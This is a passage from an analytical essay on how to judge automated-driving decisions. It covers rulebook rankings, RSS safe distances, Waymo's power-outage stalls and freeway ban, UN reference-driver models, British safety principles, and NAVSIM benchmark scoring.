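The most important rule is to avoid blockage. Clearance and lane keeping come below it, with no ranking between them, and path length comes last. Every other path beats $a$, and $c$ beats $d$. But $b$ is better on lane keeping and $c$ on clearance, so neither beats the other. A tester using this rulebook can fault a car for taking $a$ or $d$, but has to accept both $b$ and $c$.

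If lane keeping ranks above clearance, $b$ is the only best path, and $c$ is best under the opposite ranking. When the researchers ran both rankings on their research car's planner, its path past a stationary vehicle changed accordingly. The blocked path comes last under both rankings because someone decided that getting stuck is worse than passing too close. That decision rules out waiting, even though nobody estimated the risk of going.

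Censi and colleagues regard the missing ranking as useful freedom for whoever builds the car. That makes sense if nobody minds which path the car takes. But two rules may be unranked because people care a great deal and haven't agreed, in which case accepting both paths leaves the disagreement unresolved. Unranked paths also differ from equally good ones. If $b$ and $c$ were equally good, making $b$ slightly shorter would make it the better path, but in the rulebook they remain unranked however short $b$ becomes.

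Safety rules also need to be ranked against each other. In another experiment, the planner received false input that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit a vehicle there, because that gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding at-fault collisions ranked higher, it stayed in its lane, where the impact was faster.

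Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules and estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. The only priority they considered beyond discussion was that human safety comes first. They argued that regulators rather than engineers should set the priorities for safety and liability, and should do so after a public debate.

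### A safety floor

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose, sets a minimum standard of safety and leaves the car free to pursue speed and comfort above it. The model turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, starting with the rule that a car should not hit another from behind. For a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$, the minimum safe distance is

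$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\text{accel}}\, \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\, a_{\text{min brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\, a_{\text{max brake}}} \right]_+$$

Here $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most it might accelerate during that time, $a_{\text{min brake}}$ is the least it will brake afterwards, and $a_{\text{max brake}}$ is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The subscript again means that a negative result counts as zero.

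Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, and choose $\rho = 1$ s, $a_{\text{accel}} = 2$, $a_{\text{min brake}} = 4$ and $a_{\text{max brake}} = 8$ m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres before it brakes and 60.5 metres while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so

$$d_{\min} = 20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5 \text{ metres}$$

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has one second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this procedure will never hit the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. The model has a separate formula for cars driving towards each other, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states formal safety theorems for both cases.

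As an oracle, the formula can flag a car that follows too closely but not one that hangs back too far, since gaps of 60 and 160 metres both satisfy it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did want to prevent excessive caution, which they expected to confuse human drivers and block traffic. They note that a car on a multi-lane highway can't guarantee that nobody will hit it, and that forbidding such situations would keep the car in the parking lot.

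The trade-off between safety and efficiency therefore depends on the parameters. If the front car could stop instantly, the minimum distance in the example would rise to 81.5 metres. If the rear car responded in half a second and braked by at least 6 m/s², it would fall to 22 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set these values, and they accept that the values may differ between robotic cars and human drivers, so a 50-metre gap could be too short for one car and longer than necessary for another.

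A badly designed floor can also stop a car for no good reason. Wan and colleagues found an example in Apollo, which adds a 0.4-metre buffer to each obstacle beside the car's path and treats the lane as blocked if less than the car's width of 2.11 metres remains. If a lane is 2.9 metres wide and there is a cardboard box just outside each edge, the buffers leave 2.1 metres, so the car stops, although it could drive through with almost 40 centimetres to spare on each side. The buffer is sensible for an obstacle that might move or that the sensors have located poorly, but treating it as an absolute limit can keep the car stopped indefinitely over a shortfall of one centimetre.

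### Robotaxis that held up traffic

Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. Other vehicles had to use the oncoming lane to get past. The car requested remote help twice, which made matters worse, and the company eventually sent a road crew. The display inside the car showed its surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspected that the planner was at fault, but Waymo had published no explanation.

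A much larger case followed on 20 December 2025, when a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion.

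Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. The delay they cause depends on how many cars need help at the same time. If remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute but 12 arrive, 60 cars are waiting after half an hour, and a new request waits six minutes. A test with one car at one dark junction would show a delay of a few seconds, and the car would probably pass. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, a problem that is hard to solve if each car is treated as independent.

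Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It did not publish an estimate of how much risk the checks had prevented, so although outsiders can see the congestion, they can't tell whether it was right to remove some of the caution.

### Robotaxis that went too far

Waymo had already been making its cars bolder before the power failure. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive become disruptive. One regular passenger told Bindley that a Waymo had once been stuck behind a double-parked car for several minutes with her inside, but that the cars now go around.

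Ludwick's example of a necessary compromise closely resembles the cyclist scenario. A car shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but it shouldn't obstruct traffic either, so a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross the line as a human would. In rulebook terms, Waymo has ranked the rule against obstructing traffic above the rule against crossing the line in this situation.

Other behaviour that Bindley describes is harder to defend. Police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo in September 2025 after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. A pedestrian said a car had started accelerating as soon as he was past its front. These are single incidents, and nobody has shown that the new tuning caused them. Compared with human drivers, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse, but a fleet-wide figure can't show whether the newer, bolder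 manoeuvres are safer than the old ones.

At the time, California police couldn't issue a citation to a car without a driver. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that new state rules allow it. Citations should help to document illegal U-turns but are less likely to document a needless wait.

The most serious official judgement against Waymo for driving with too little caution came in November 2026. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. The department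 called their operation there an "imminent hazard" and noted similar incidents in May. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. That doesn't refute the department, which was judging the risk the cars had created for construction workers and others. But boldness may not have caused the incidents. A car can drive into a closure it hasn't recognised without choosing to take a risk, and the department cited repeated entry into construction zones, not an assertive driving style.

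Passing the patrol vehicles shows why efficiency is difficult to score. It was wrong on the freeway because the patrol vehicles were driving slowly on purpose, but a test that rewards saved time would reward it. Waymo does want its cars to go around a slow or stopped delivery truck. The two situations may look similar in a log of positions and speeds, so a tester also needs to know why the other vehicles are slow.

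### When waiting is the greater risk

Several of these cases support the argument that too much caution is dangerous. Wan and colleagues point out that a stopped car can force others into the oncoming lane, and that needless emergency braking is hazardous in places such as highway exit ramps. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* that overly conservative or unclear behaviour confuses other drivers and may lead to further conflicts or accidents. They cite Cruise robotaxis that got stuck at a San Francisco intersection in 2022.

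The argument is easier to assess with separate risks for the two choices. Let $q$ be the collision probability if the car waits and $d$ the delay from waiting, with $p$ (the risk of going) and $w$ (the cost of a collision in seconds) as at the parked van. Waiting is the better choice only if

$$w\,(p - q) > d$$

If $q$ is at least as large as $p$, waiting is worse whatever $w$ is. A smaller $q$ can also make waiting worse. At the parked van, where waiting supposedly carried no risk, a risk of two in a million would be enough to make going the better choice for the average driver.

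But a tester needs at least a rough estimate of $p - q$ to call a wait excessive, and the evidence so far doesn't provide one. Wan et al. and Dong et al. explain how caution could cause crashes but don't measure how often it does, or compare that with the crashes it prevents. Without that comparison, a tester who objects to a long wait may be objecting only to the delay.

This reply is strongest where going carries a real but unknown risk. In simpler situations, a rough upper limit on $p$ is enough. If the boxes beside the road can't move and the car has room to pass, stopping forever is a mistake at any plausible value of $w$. Wan and colleagues found nine such faults in Apollo and another open-source system, Autoware, without estimating collision probabilities. They used planning invariants, which are conditions under which an added object should not change the car's decision. The cyclist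 on the road with double yellow lines is a harder case. Forty seconds behind the cyclist is probably too long if the opposite lane is visibly empty for half a kilometre, but a good driver may accept the same wait if there is a bend ahead.

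## Which driver sets the standard

Whether forty seconds is too long for a car to stay behind a cyclist depends on which driver the tester compares the car with. Testers call this real or simulated driver the reference driver, and there are four main candidates.

| Reference driver | Permits | Forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical average of all drivers | Any single decision, if the fleet's crash rate is low enough | A fleet that crashes more often than people do overall |
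| Skilled driver | Manoeuvres that are safe only with quick reactions and good anticipation | Delays and crashes that skill would have avoided |
| "Careful and competent" driver of traffic law | Crashes that reasonable care could not have prevented | Crashes that reasonable care would have prevented |
| Idealised attentive driver | Crashes that nobody could have prevented even while watching the danger | Late reactions caused by inattention |

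The average crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose attentive driving makes up nine-tenths of all kilometres and produces one crash per million kilometres, while the remaining tenth produces 20 per million. The average is then 2.9. An ADS with two crashes per million kilometres would crash about 30% less often than average but twice as often as an attentive driver.

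Averaging drivers' behaviour also makes little sense for a single decision. If half of all drivers go round a parked van at once and the other half wait 12 seconds for an oncoming car to pass, the average wait is six seconds, but a driver who pulled out then would be in the oncoming car's path.

Using a skilled driver as the standard lets the tester count a needless wait as a fault, but an ADS with slower reactions may not be able to copy that driver's manoeuvre safely. Skilled drivers can also be careless. For example, a racing driver might read messages on the motorway.

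Waymo's idealised driver is a model called NIEON, for a non-impaired road user with eyes on the conflict. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes it as a model based on surprise. For example, the simulated driver expects a neighbouring car to stay in its lane, sees it do something else, and responds as that expectation changes. Nobody is this attentive all the time, so NIEON should be a harder standard than the average driver. But it models how people respond to a developing conflict, so it doesn't determine whether a car should go round a van when nothing surprising has happened.

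### A simulated driver with a fixed delay

UN Regulation 157 describes a careful and competent driver numerically. The regulation, published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on highways. It includes two simulated drivers for three hazards. In a cut-in, another car suddenly merges in front. In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and may reveal a stopped vehicle. The third hazard is sudden braking by the car ahead.

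If the simulated driver avoids a crash, the scenario counts as preventable and the ADS must avoid it too. If the simulated driver crashes, the scenario counts as unpreventable, although UNECE expects an ADS to manage some of these as well. Let $R(s) = 1$ if the simulated driver avoids a crash in scenario $s$, and $A(s) = 1$ if the ADS does. Then the test reports a fault when

$$R(s) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad A(s) = 0$$

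A simulated driver who reacts too slowly therefore causes missed faults, and one who reacts too early causes false alarms.

UNECE's "Performance model 1" has a fixed delay. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. The other car can wander up to 0.375 metres either side of the centre of its lane without any response.
2. When it moves further than that, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
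3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking can start.
4. The driver brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
5. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. The driver never steers.

In an invented example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second and a car ahead in the next lane at 15, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. The other car moves into the ego vehicle's lane at a sideways speed of 1.5 metres per second. It leaves the wandering zone after 0.25 seconds, and the simulated driver starts braking 1.15 seconds later. The gap has shrunk by 14 metres by then, and slowing to the other car's speed takes another 9.5 metres. The simulated driver avoids a crash only if the other car was at least 23.5 metres ahead when it began to change lanes.

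The delay is the same no matter how fast the other car moves. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars are 1.8 metres wide. If the other car drifts across at 0.5 metres per second, it is 10 centimetres over the line when braking can start. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over and already in the ego vehicle's path. An attentive person would probably notice the faster movement sooner.

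Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for these values, although the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has published some background. Changing any of the delays changes which crashes count as faults and which are excusable.

### A simulated driver who brakes in proportion

"Performance model 2", also known as the Fuzzy Safety Model, anticipates a collision and brakes according to how serious the threat is. It has no wandering zone for cut-ins. If a slower car ahead is moving towards the ego vehicle's lane, the model first checks whether

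$$\frac{\text{sideways gap}}{\text{sideways speed}} < \frac{\text{gap ahead} + \text{length of both cars}}{\text{closing speed}} + 0.1$$

The left side is the time until the other car reaches the ego vehicle's path. The right side is roughly the time until the ego vehicle has passed it completely. If the inequality holds, the two cars may collide.

The model then calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score, PFS, is 0 if the ego vehicle could stop comfortably even if the other car suddenly braked hard. It rises to 1 as the gap shrinks to the point where stopping would take maximum braking. The critical score, CFS, assumes that the other car keeps its speed, and rises above 0 once comfortable braking would no longer be enough. With comfortable braking at 4 m/s² and maximum braking at 6, the deceleration is

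$$b = \begin{cases} 4 \times \text{PFS} & \text{if CFS} = 0 \\ 4 + 2 \times \text{CFS} & \text{if CFS} > 0 \end{cases}$$

The fuzzy model starts braking 0.75 seconds after it identifies the risk. In the fast lane change example, that is 0.65 seconds earlier than the fixed-delay model. The fuzzy model brakes less hard but avoids a crash if the lane change begins at least 18 metres ahead. If the lane change begins 20 metres ahead, a crash is therefore preventable under the fuzzy model but not under the fixed-delay model. UNECE offers both models as guidance without ranking them.

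The fuzzy model may also brake when no lane change is coming. Suppose the other car is 60 metres ahead and drifts towards the line at 0.3 metres per second. With a sideways gap of 1.7 metres and cars 4.5 metres long, the left side of the inequality is 5.7 seconds and the right side is 7. The critical score is 0 and the proactive score is 0.88, so the model plans to brake at 3.5 m/s². The fixed-delay model would not brake until the gap to the car ahead was below 20 metres. If the other driver corrects the drift a second later, the fuzzy model will have braked firmly without needing to.

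### How the models compare with real drivers

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes recorded in SHRP2, an American study that monitored more than 3,000 volunteer drivers for up to three years. In each event, a slower car cut in front of the volunteer, who had to brake suddenly.

The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from video, radar and speed data. They then removed the volunteer's braking and kept the car at a constant speed from that moment until one of the simulated drivers took over to brake. The car cutting in always followed its recorded path.

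| | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Braking was necessary to avoid a crash in 24 of the 38 events, and the fixed-delay model failed in three of those 24. In all three, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast. The arithmetic predicts this weakness, since in the invented example a driver who braked just as hard but half a second sooner would have needed a gap of 18.5 metres instead of 23.5.

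The fuzzy model braked more than two seconds before the human in five events. In one, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the fixed-delay model is neither competent nor careful and that the fuzzy model may be too careful. An ADS that only had to match the fixed-delay model could crash where people don't. The fuzzy model could make the test too strict. It might already be braking for an early drift that even a careful human would ignore, and so avoid a crash that the human could not when the other car suddenly changes lanes.

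But braking later than a human is not always a mistake. In 14 of the events, the cars would not have touched even if nobody had braked. The fixed-delay model did not brake at all in four events, and none of those ended in a crash.

### What near-crashes leave out

The human drivers had no crashes because the researchers selected only near-crashes. Suppose two equally good drivers, Anna and Ben, each crash in 10% of 1,000 dangerous cut-ins, independently of each other. If a researcher keeps only the 900 cut-ins in which Anna didn't crash, Ben will crash in about 90 of them and Anna in none. The researcher has thrown away the 100 in which Anna crashed, and Ben would have avoided crashing in about 90 of those.

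Leaving out crashes probably explains little of the difference between the humans and the fixed-delay model. The database search found 685 events, only three of them crashes, so the exclusion hid few human failures. If the model crashed at that rate, the chance of three or more crashes in 38 events would be below one in a thousand. The 38 events may have been more dangerous than the rest, since the selection removed slow and harmless cut-ins, but the model's three crashes also have a clear cause in its design.

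How events were selected is a bigger problem for the verdict on the fuzzy model. SHRP2 found them partly by looking for hard braking, so it may have missed drivers who saw the cut-in coming and eased off early. The sample therefore lacks some of the most careful drivers, and if the model brakes earlier than the drivers in the sample, that does not prove it is too cautious.

Better evidence comes from ordinary traffic. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas et al., 2022) applied both models to drone recordings of German highways. According to Olleja and colleagues, the fuzzy model often responded to cars that never crossed the lane marking. The near-crashes could not have revealed this fault because they all involved real cut-ins.

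The sample also skewed young, with about 66% of drivers under 35, compared with 32% of licensed drivers in the United States. Younger drivers tend to notice hazards more slowly, so a model that brakes even later than they do looks worse. But excluding distracted drivers shifted the sample towards safer driving. The researchers also left out drivers who steered to safety, and could not rule out that some of the others had braked for something else on the road.

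Even a corrected model would apply only to a few highway emergencies. It simulates a driver who can brake but not steer, so it can't be used to judge whether a car should go around a parked van.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two sets of general rules for automated driving, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. Under Regulation 185, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The regulation calls this "a general concept", and the sentence that sets it out contains no reaction times or braking rates.

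Regulation 185 is still a draft, according to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

A manufacturer will have to use a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, to show that it meets the standard. Either an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case, depending on which set of rules applies, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe this approach as a deliberate choice to rely less on strict test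 methods and pass/fail criteria.

Manufacturers are therefore left to define the competent and careful driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom proposed guidance in May 2026 under which they would explain how they determine and apply the concept. Under a July version, summarised in another GlobalAutoRegs entry, they may use a reference driver, a list of good behaviours or both, with no single approach presumed better. They would also be expected to select and interpret data on human drivers appropriately. The group drafting the guidance planned for its adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

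This avoids writing another faulty model into law. But one manufacturer could use something like NIEON while another uses a more forgiving simulated driver, and both could call the result competent and careful. Whether this matters will depend on how rigorously assessors question the manufacturers. Regulation 157's numbers may be wrong, but outsiders could check them, as Olleja and colleagues did, whereas they can't check a reference driver that appears only in a confidential safety case.

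### How Britain separates careful from average

The British government published draft safety principles for self-driving vehicles on 17 June 2026, in a consultation that closed on 9 September. The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the minimum standard at the level of "careful and competent human drivers".

The paper sets the standard above the average driver because the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated, and people who have the skill to drive well but don't always take care. In the earlier example, removing that kind of driving lowers the rate from 2.9 crashes per million kilometres to 1, so an ADS would have to be about 66% safer than average to match careful driving. The paper cites Waymo research in which the company's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That would be enough in the example, but nobody knows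 the gap between average and careful driving precisely enough to say the same of real roads.

The tenth draft principle comes closest to a definition a tester could use. Under it, any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". These conditions mostly describe care and leave competence largely unspecified, since a nervous beginner who is sober, attentive and law-abiding meets all three.

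It also removes some sensible driving. A driver who illegally crosses a solid line to pass a slow cyclist drops out of the comparison, even if most people would approve of the manoeuvre. In the remaining data, careful drivers would appear to always stay behind the cyclist.

The government considered a standard higher than "careful and competent", which some respondents to an earlier call for evidence found too low for machines that never get tired. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. The paper notes that many of the behaviours proposed for the higher standard also appeared on lists for the lower one, and warns that British requirements beyond the UN's would delay deployment and its safety benefits. The delay is a reasonable concern, but the difficulty of measurement is a weaker argument because, as the paper acknowledges, no clear definition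 of the lower standard emerged either.

In six public workshops, people were more willing to accept the standard once they understood that it was higher than average. They also found the phrase ambiguous.

### Scoring careful and competent driving

Respondents suggested a numerical standard, either a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or performance equal to the safest few per cent of them. The British paper rejects a numerical target because small trials won't produce enough data for statistically significant results, and because collision figures are available only after the vehicles are on the road.

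The alternative is to score driving behaviour. An examiner can score a single drive without waiting for a collision, and can fault poor observation or an abrupt manoeuvre even when it did no harm. The British agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have adapted the framework that human examiners use and applied it to automated vehicles, intending it first for commercial pilot schemes.

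The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar assessment for lane keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That is much closer to the skilled driver than to a sober and attentive member of the public. The same legal phrase could therefore lead to different verdicts in Britain and the Netherlands. A hesitant but lawful drive might match the drivers in a British comparison and still fall below the Dutch standard.

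Automatic indicators could supplement an examiner. GlobalAutoRegs summarises European Commission research that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Such indicators can flag dangerous driving in large amounts of data, but these two would not detect excessive caution, such as waiting behind a van indefinitely.

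### Whether a legal minimum can identify the best action

That example supports the more general argument that a tester can't use the law to decide which action is best, because the law sets a minimum for safety and many actions may meet it.

The numbers from the parked van show how this works. Let $r(a)$ be the collision probability of action $a$, and $r_0$ the highest probability that the standard allows. The standard accepts every action with

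$$r(a) \le r_0$$

Suppose the limit on collision risk, $r_0$, is 0.000002. The skilled driver's risk from going is 0.000001, so either going or waiting meets the standard. Going is the better choice if a collision counts as much as 5,000,000 seconds of delay, but the standard doesn't rank one above the other. The average driver's risk from going is 0.000004, so that driver has to wait.

A minimum standard can exclude the action with the lowest loss. If a collision counts as a loss of only 2,000,000 seconds, the average driver's loss is 8 seconds for going and 12 for waiting, but the standard still forbids going. That may be a good reason to have a minimum, since the oncoming driver never agreed to such a low value.

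The argument is weaker in emergencies than in ordinary decisions, most of which leave more than one safe option. If a car cuts in close ahead and only prompt braking will prevent a crash, braking is the only action that meets the minimum, so the standard identifies it. Regulation 157 applies its reference driver to emergencies of this kind, which is why the reference driver can work there as an oracle.

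A stronger objection is that the law describes a careful and competent driver, not just a level of risk, and such a driver also makes progress. Examiners in the British driving test can record a fault for undue hesitation, so a standard based on what careful and competent drivers do could count a two-minute wait behind a van as a fault when the opposite lane is empty.

The objection is right about the concept, but the British draft makes little use of it. None of its ten principles mentions delay or the flow of traffic. The closest are requirements to behave predictably and to respond to hazards with "timely and contextually appropriate action". An assessor could stretch either to cover a needless wait. But to be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally, and a car waiting behind a van usually meets both conditions. However, one respondent warned that overcautious vehicles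 might provoke people to drive aggressively, which would make excessive caution a safety issue.

The legal texts also tend to set standards for driving as a whole. Regulation 157 defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. A system could make a poor choice at every parked van and still avoid unreasonable risk under that definition by braking unusually well on the highway.

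A tester therefore needs more than the legal phrase to call the car's wait a mistake. It would help to know how many careful and competent drivers go round a van like this, how long the others wait, and whether people who watch the recording agree that the car should have gone round it.

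## Using people's judgements and recorded driving as the reference

To find out what people would do at a parked van, a tester can either use a recording of a human driving through the same scene or ask a panel of people to watch the car's path and rate it. Either way, the standard becomes those particular people's choices, and the tester may not know how well they drive.

### Distance from a recorded path

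Researchers often score a planned path by its average displacement error (ADE), which is its average distance from the path a human drove. Let $p_t$ be the car's planned position at moment $t$ and $h_t$ the human's recorded position. Over $T$ moments,

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_t - h_t \rVert$$

where the double bars mean straight-line distance.

In an invented example, a human driver approaches a red light on a road with two lanes in the same direction. A vehicle is already waiting in each lane. The human driver stays in the left lane and stops 1.5 metres behind the vehicle there. Car A plans to move to the right lane and stop level with the human driver, which is just as good. Car B plans to stay in the left lane but brakes too late.

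| Distance from the human (metres) | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Car B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Car B hits the vehicle in front, yet its error is only a third of car A's.

Recording more drivers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half of all drivers pass two metres to the left of a traffic cone and half pass two metres to the right. A car that takes the left-hand path is in the same place as half of the drivers when it passes the cone and four metres from the other half, so its average distance from the drivers is two metres. A car that drives into the cone is two metres from every driver, so its average distance is also two metres.

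The benchmark paper *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that planned using only the car's own motion, without camera images, and still matched the best displacement errors on the popular nuScenes dataset. About 75% of the scenes in that dataset involve simple straight driving, so a car that carries on as before will usually end up close to where the human driver did.

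*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared the ADE of 83 planners with their scores when driving in a simulator and found almost no correlation. A recorded path is still useful as proof that a human got through the scene that way, but it can't show that other ways were worse.

### Scoring safety and progress

The NAVSIM benchmark checks what would happen if the car followed its plan. The planner receives sensor data from a recorded scene and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

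$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

with these parts:

- NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user.
- DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise.
- EP is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, could safely achieve.
- TTC is 1 if the time to collision never falls below a set limit and 0 otherwise.
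- C measures comfort.

Car B now scores zero for hitting the other vehicle, while car A can get full marks despite choosing a different lane from the human.

The weights still trade safety against delay. A car that is comfortable and follows the other rules scores 7/12, or 58%, whether it keeps a safe margin but makes no progress or makes full progress but breaks the time-to-collision limit. Dauner and colleagues took the weights from PDM-Closed and an earlier competition. They found that equal weights would have left the top three entries in their own competition in the same order. This supports using the weights to rank whole planners, but it doesn't show that the best action at a particular van would score highest.

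The progress score also depends on how far another planner, PDM-Closed, calculates that the car could safely travel. If that distance is less than five metres, NAVSIM disregards a low progress score. A car could therefore wait behind a van without penalty wherever PDM-Closed finds no way past, even if a skilled driver would find one.

Human drivers score 94.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM's standard test scenes. This score is somewhat inflated because Dauner and colleagues removed scenes in which the human scored below 80, to exclude labelling errors and ensure that every scene had an acceptable solution. Humans scored about 91 before this filtering.

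Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, raised a planner's score to 94.7, almost exactly the human figure. But the two totals are made up differently:

| | Collisions (NC) | Time to collision (TTC) | Progress (EP) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| Planner | 99.0 | 96.8 | 91.8 | 94.7 |

The planner made more progress than the humans but was less safe. A collision score of 99.0 means that it caused a collision in 1% to 2% of these four-second scenes. Some of those collisions would not happen on a real road, because the recorded vehicles repeat their reactions to the human driver and can't brake for the planner. Even so, a score of 94.7 doesn't show that the planner drives as well as a person.

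### When a human's offence excuses the car

Cao and colleagues' paper introduced a second version of NAVSIM, in which other vehicles react to the car. It also adds a second stage that starts from positions near where the human ended up, to test whether the planner can recover from small deviations. The new score is

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,(\text{EP} + \text{TTC}) + 2\,(\text{LK} + \text{HC} + \text{EC})}{16}$$

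DDC penalises driving against the lane's direction, TLC penalises running red lights, and LK measures lane keeping. HC and EC replace the old comfort score. HC measures how smoothly the plan continues the car's earlier motion, and EC measures how well successive plans agree.

Before combining the parts, NAVSIM waives any penalty for a rule that the recorded human also broke in the same scene. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) writes the waiver for a subscore $m$ as

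$$\text{filter}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(\text{human}) = 0 \\ m(\text{car}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Cao and colleagues' formula applies the filter to all nine subscores. *DriveWLA* (2026), which used a corrected version of the official software, lists only eight, omitting EC. *WA-JEPA* (2026) says the filter applies to the original scenes of the first stage, which makes sense because no human drove from the second stage's artificial starting points.

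Cao and colleagues had a sensible reason for the waiver: they wanted to avoid penalising cars for errors in the data or for justified manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. But the waiver also means that identical driving can get different scores depending on what the recorded human did. Suppose a car goes round a parked van, scoring 0 for driving direction and 1 for everything else. Its total is 0 if the human waited behind the van, but 100% if the human went round and also scored 0 for direction. The score doesn't show whether the human was a skilled driver, an average one or in a hurry.

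The filter can also penalise a car more for copying a human's minor offence than for copying a serious one. The direction score can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the waiver applies only if the human scored 0, so exactly copying a minor offence halves the car's total while copying a serious one has no effect. The waiver also covers progress. If the human scored 0 for progress, perhaps by waiting needlessly, any car tested in that scene gets full marks for it, even if it also waits needlessly.

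Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the waiver could hide important failures, since "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety". Requiring several human drivers to have made the same choice would be safer, but a recording normally contains only one driver at a time.

Cao and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.89 between their two-stage score and planners' results in a full simulation. This is much higher than the correlation for ADE, but the two-stage and simulation scores use similar measures of safety, progress and comfort. The result shows that a test requiring less computation can predict the results of a full simulation, but not that either would agree with a good driver. The researchers don't claim any correlation with performance on real roads.

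### Whether people agree with a simulator's verdict

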